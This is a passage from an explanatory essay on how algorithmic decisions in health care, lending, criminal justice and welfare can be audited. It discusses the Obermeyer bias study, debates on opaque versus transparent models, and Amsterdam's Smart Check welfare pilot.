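This would catch an official who made exceptions for friends or changed the rule halfway through. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Australia's welfare department could have proved that it followed its income-averaging formula exactly. The lender could likewise give the loan applicant with a namesake a valid proof that it had applied its scorecard correctly, even though the record it used was false.

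### Auditing the results

An outcome audit checks whether decisions were good, whatever rule produced them. The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments.

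They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and other health records. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score would be equally ill on average:

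E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where R is the score and H is a measure of health.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

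The algorithm was biased against Black patients because it predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. A transparent model that predicted costs would have had the same bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues had more information than most auditors. They knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, and they had health records for patients at every score. They point out that outside researchers can document a disparity but usually have to guess at its cause.

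An audit of this kind can easily miss a mistake in one person's case. Suppose a lender decides on 10,000 applications and wrongly refuses 20 people because it confused them with namesakes. That lowers its approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and if the mix-ups affect all groups equally, comparing groups does not reveal them. Conversely, Kroll and colleagues point out that people who check only their own decisions cannot discover discrimination and have no reason to report mistakes in their favour.

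### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London argued in a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions that medicine has often relied on treatments without a good theory of why they work. According to Buijsman, London sees no reason to hold software to a higher standard than doctors. If an explainable tool is less accurate, patients suffer missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests.

Some people who take this side require more than accuracy on a test set. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, would trust an opaque system only if its developers had built and maintained it by reliable methods and its output made sense as evidence. They would reject a program that rated people's criminality from their faces even if it scored well, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality.

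Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to finance and criminal justice. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after release, which they consider more practical than explaining every system. They add that testing must not become an excuse for opacity where explanations are affordable.

Medicine is a favourable case for this view because doctor and patient usually agree on what counts as success, but a welfare office may count a stopped benefit as a success when the recipient does not. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas developers often test only whether a model's outputs match past decisions. If those decisions were biased or mistaken, a model can score well by repeating them.

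Buijsman's own objection is that an accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions once people use it. In one experiment he cites, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. Others saw advice from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, but they got only 53.9 percent right, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

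People can also trust advice too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Those given an AI that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

These two studies do not show that explanations would have helped. An experiment on reasoning puzzles is more relevant, because some participants got only a chatbot's answers while others also got explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. But Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods bring little or no benefit, and Haag's figures suggest the same. Buijsman also accepts that his argument about outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still leads to better decisions.

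An audit should therefore test the official and the model together. A Swedish study of breast cancer screening tested a similar pairing. One radiologist and an AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, examined scans independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This detected cancer better and saved work, without anyone having to understand how the AI analyzed a scan.

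### Opacity as a choice

Kroll and colleagues accept that some secrecy is reasonable, for instance to stop tax cheats from learning how to avoid an audit. Cofone and Strandburg are more suspicious of it. They describe a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf but has different interests and is hard to supervise. Here the public is the principal, and the agencies and companies that make important decisions are its agents.

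Decision-makers may spend too little on a good model, or guard mainly against the mistakes that get them blamed. People are much more likely to notice when a court releases a defendant who then commits a crime than when it keeps a harmless defendant in jail. Secrecy makes both kinds of neglect easier to get away with, so Cofone and Strandburg do not think decision-makers should decide for themselves how much to disclose.

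They argue that disclosure leads to serious gaming only when four conditions hold. The model must use imperfect stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure, people must be able to change those inputs, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must make people look more eligible without making them so. A borrower who starts paying bills on time is not gaming a credit score, because she has become a better borrower. Defendants cannot change their age or past record, so there is much less reason to hide how COMPAS weighted these in Loomis's score.

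Trade secrecy is supposed to let companies recover what they spend on innovation. Cofone and Strandburg find this a weak reason for secrecy when a government pays for a custom-made system, since the price already covers its development. The reason is stronger for a product that a company sells to many customers.

Even complexity can be a choice, because designers may use an opaque model where a transparent one would do nearly as well. A developer who cannot explain a complex model can still disclose its training data and its objective, which was the most important thing to know about the health algorithm.

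Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's errors to decide when more about it must be disclosed. Suppose two tools each assess 1,000 defendants and get 100 wrong.

| | Harmless people detained | Dangerous people released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Tool B | 95 | 5 | 90% |

Lopsided errors like Tool B's, or large differences in error rates between social groups, would create a presumption that a tool's makers must disclose more. The makers could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. A cancer test that raises many false alarms but misses few cancers should be easy to justify. Publishing the error rates would not help a cheat or a competitor, and the makers could disclose any further details only to an oversight body.

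Some errors are invisible. A detained defendant cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble, and a refused borrower cannot show that she would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg expect decision-makers to neglect these errors. A lender could estimate them by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but a court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous.

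### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Rudin's solution is to avoid black boxes entirely for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 paper, she argued that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original.

Rudin also disputes that transparent models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income. One of her examples is a short list of rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS at predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A young man could see from these rules that his sex counted against him, which Loomis was never able to establish about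 COMPAS.

Babic and Cohen also prefer transparent models to post-hoc explanations, but they think transparency means accepting lower accuracy in some areas, including parts of medicine, where the most accurate models cannot be made simple.

The evidence suggests that using a more explainable model often means little loss of accuracy. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg likewise conclude that the loss is often small. This is compatible with Babic and Cohen's view, because assessing a borrower from a short table of facts is a very different task from reading a lung scan. The studies predate the wide use of large language models, so they provide little evidence about software that reads a whole application letter.

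A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if transparency helps people get mistakes corrected. Suppose an opaque model and a transparent one each make 10,000 decisions, the first with 86 percent accuracy and the second with 85 percent. The opaque model makes 1,400 mistakes and the transparent one makes 1,500. If people get 5 percent of the opaque model's mistakes corrected, 1,330 remain. The transparent model leaves fewer mistakes if people get more than 170 of its mistakes corrected, or just over 11 percent. It is uncertain whether they would, since many of them would also need to see their records.

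### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot tested a relatively transparent model on real welfare applications. The city used an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form calculates a score as

s(x) = g(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)).

Amsterdam's system scored applications using 15 characteristics of the applicant, such as total assets or past benefits. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and investigators then examined them. Each characteristic affected the score independently of the others, so an expert could plot its effect as a curve. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of one answer depended on the others.

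The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes extensive safeguards. The city left out gender, nationality and age, avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcodes, and consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte. A council that represents welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics but still opposed the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

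The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
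| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. When groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on all such measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

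In tests on past applications, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had needed investigating, they gave Western cases more weight and non-Western cases less, and they did the opposite among the rest. The gap almost disappeared, and the city went ahead with the pilot.

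From June to August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at choosing them. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but it would not have explained the new bias.

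Chance may account for some of that bias. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14.6 percent of women and 12 percent of men, the gap would be 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The real rates may have been different. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the city ran the tests itself and could not fully reproduce its results.

The city found the bias against women by comparing results. Reading the model's 15 curves would not have revealed it, because gender was not one of the inputs. But auditors find only the differences they check for. Lighthouse Reports discovered that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, which the city had not checked, and that reweighting had made this worse. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination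 can only really be established once it has happened. That is a reason to start with a small pilot.

Rudin does not claim that transparent models are automatically fair, so the experiment does not refute her. Amsterdam also did not run a black box alongside Smart Check, so nobody knows which would have been more biased. The city's openness had benefits. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the model and documents immediately, whereas reporters had fought for over a year to get such material elsewhere. The city also stopped the pilot in November 2023, within months of the first live results, while Rotterdam had used its model for about four years.

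The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What each remedy can catch

Each of these remedies detects some faults and misses others. The table also includes evidence access, which lets an affected person see her records and have the decision rerun with corrected data.

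| Remedy | Error in one person's data | Bias against a group | Unlawful rule | Useless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the agency followed its rule | No | Only if the rule openly uses a forbidden input | Only if a court can see the rule | No |
| Outcome audit | Only if it rechecks her case | Yes, for the groups it compares | Sometimes, if the results break the law | Yes |
| Transparent model | Only if she also sees her data | Sometimes, but not through hidden stand-ins | Yes, if someone checks it against the law | Not without testing |
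| Evidence access | Yes | Rarely, without other people's data | Sometimes, with legal help | No |

Whether an audit works can depend on what the auditors compare. Auditors would have found many false Robodebt debts by comparing a sample with people's fortnightly payslips, but almost nothing wrong by checking the debts against the department's own formula. Even with the payslips, only someone who knew both the formula and the law could have said that averaging people's income was unlawful.

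An office can test whether a model is useful by investigating some people the model selects and others chosen at random, then comparing the results. Rotterdam's evaluation found its model 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks found a problem in 10 of every 100 cases, checking 100 people selected by the model would find 15 problems, and the other 85 people would be investigated unnecessarily. A council could decide from those figures whether the model was worth using, without seeing any of its 500 decision trees.

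Somebody still has to carry out the checks. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that, like Rotterdam, it had never audited its scoring model for bias.
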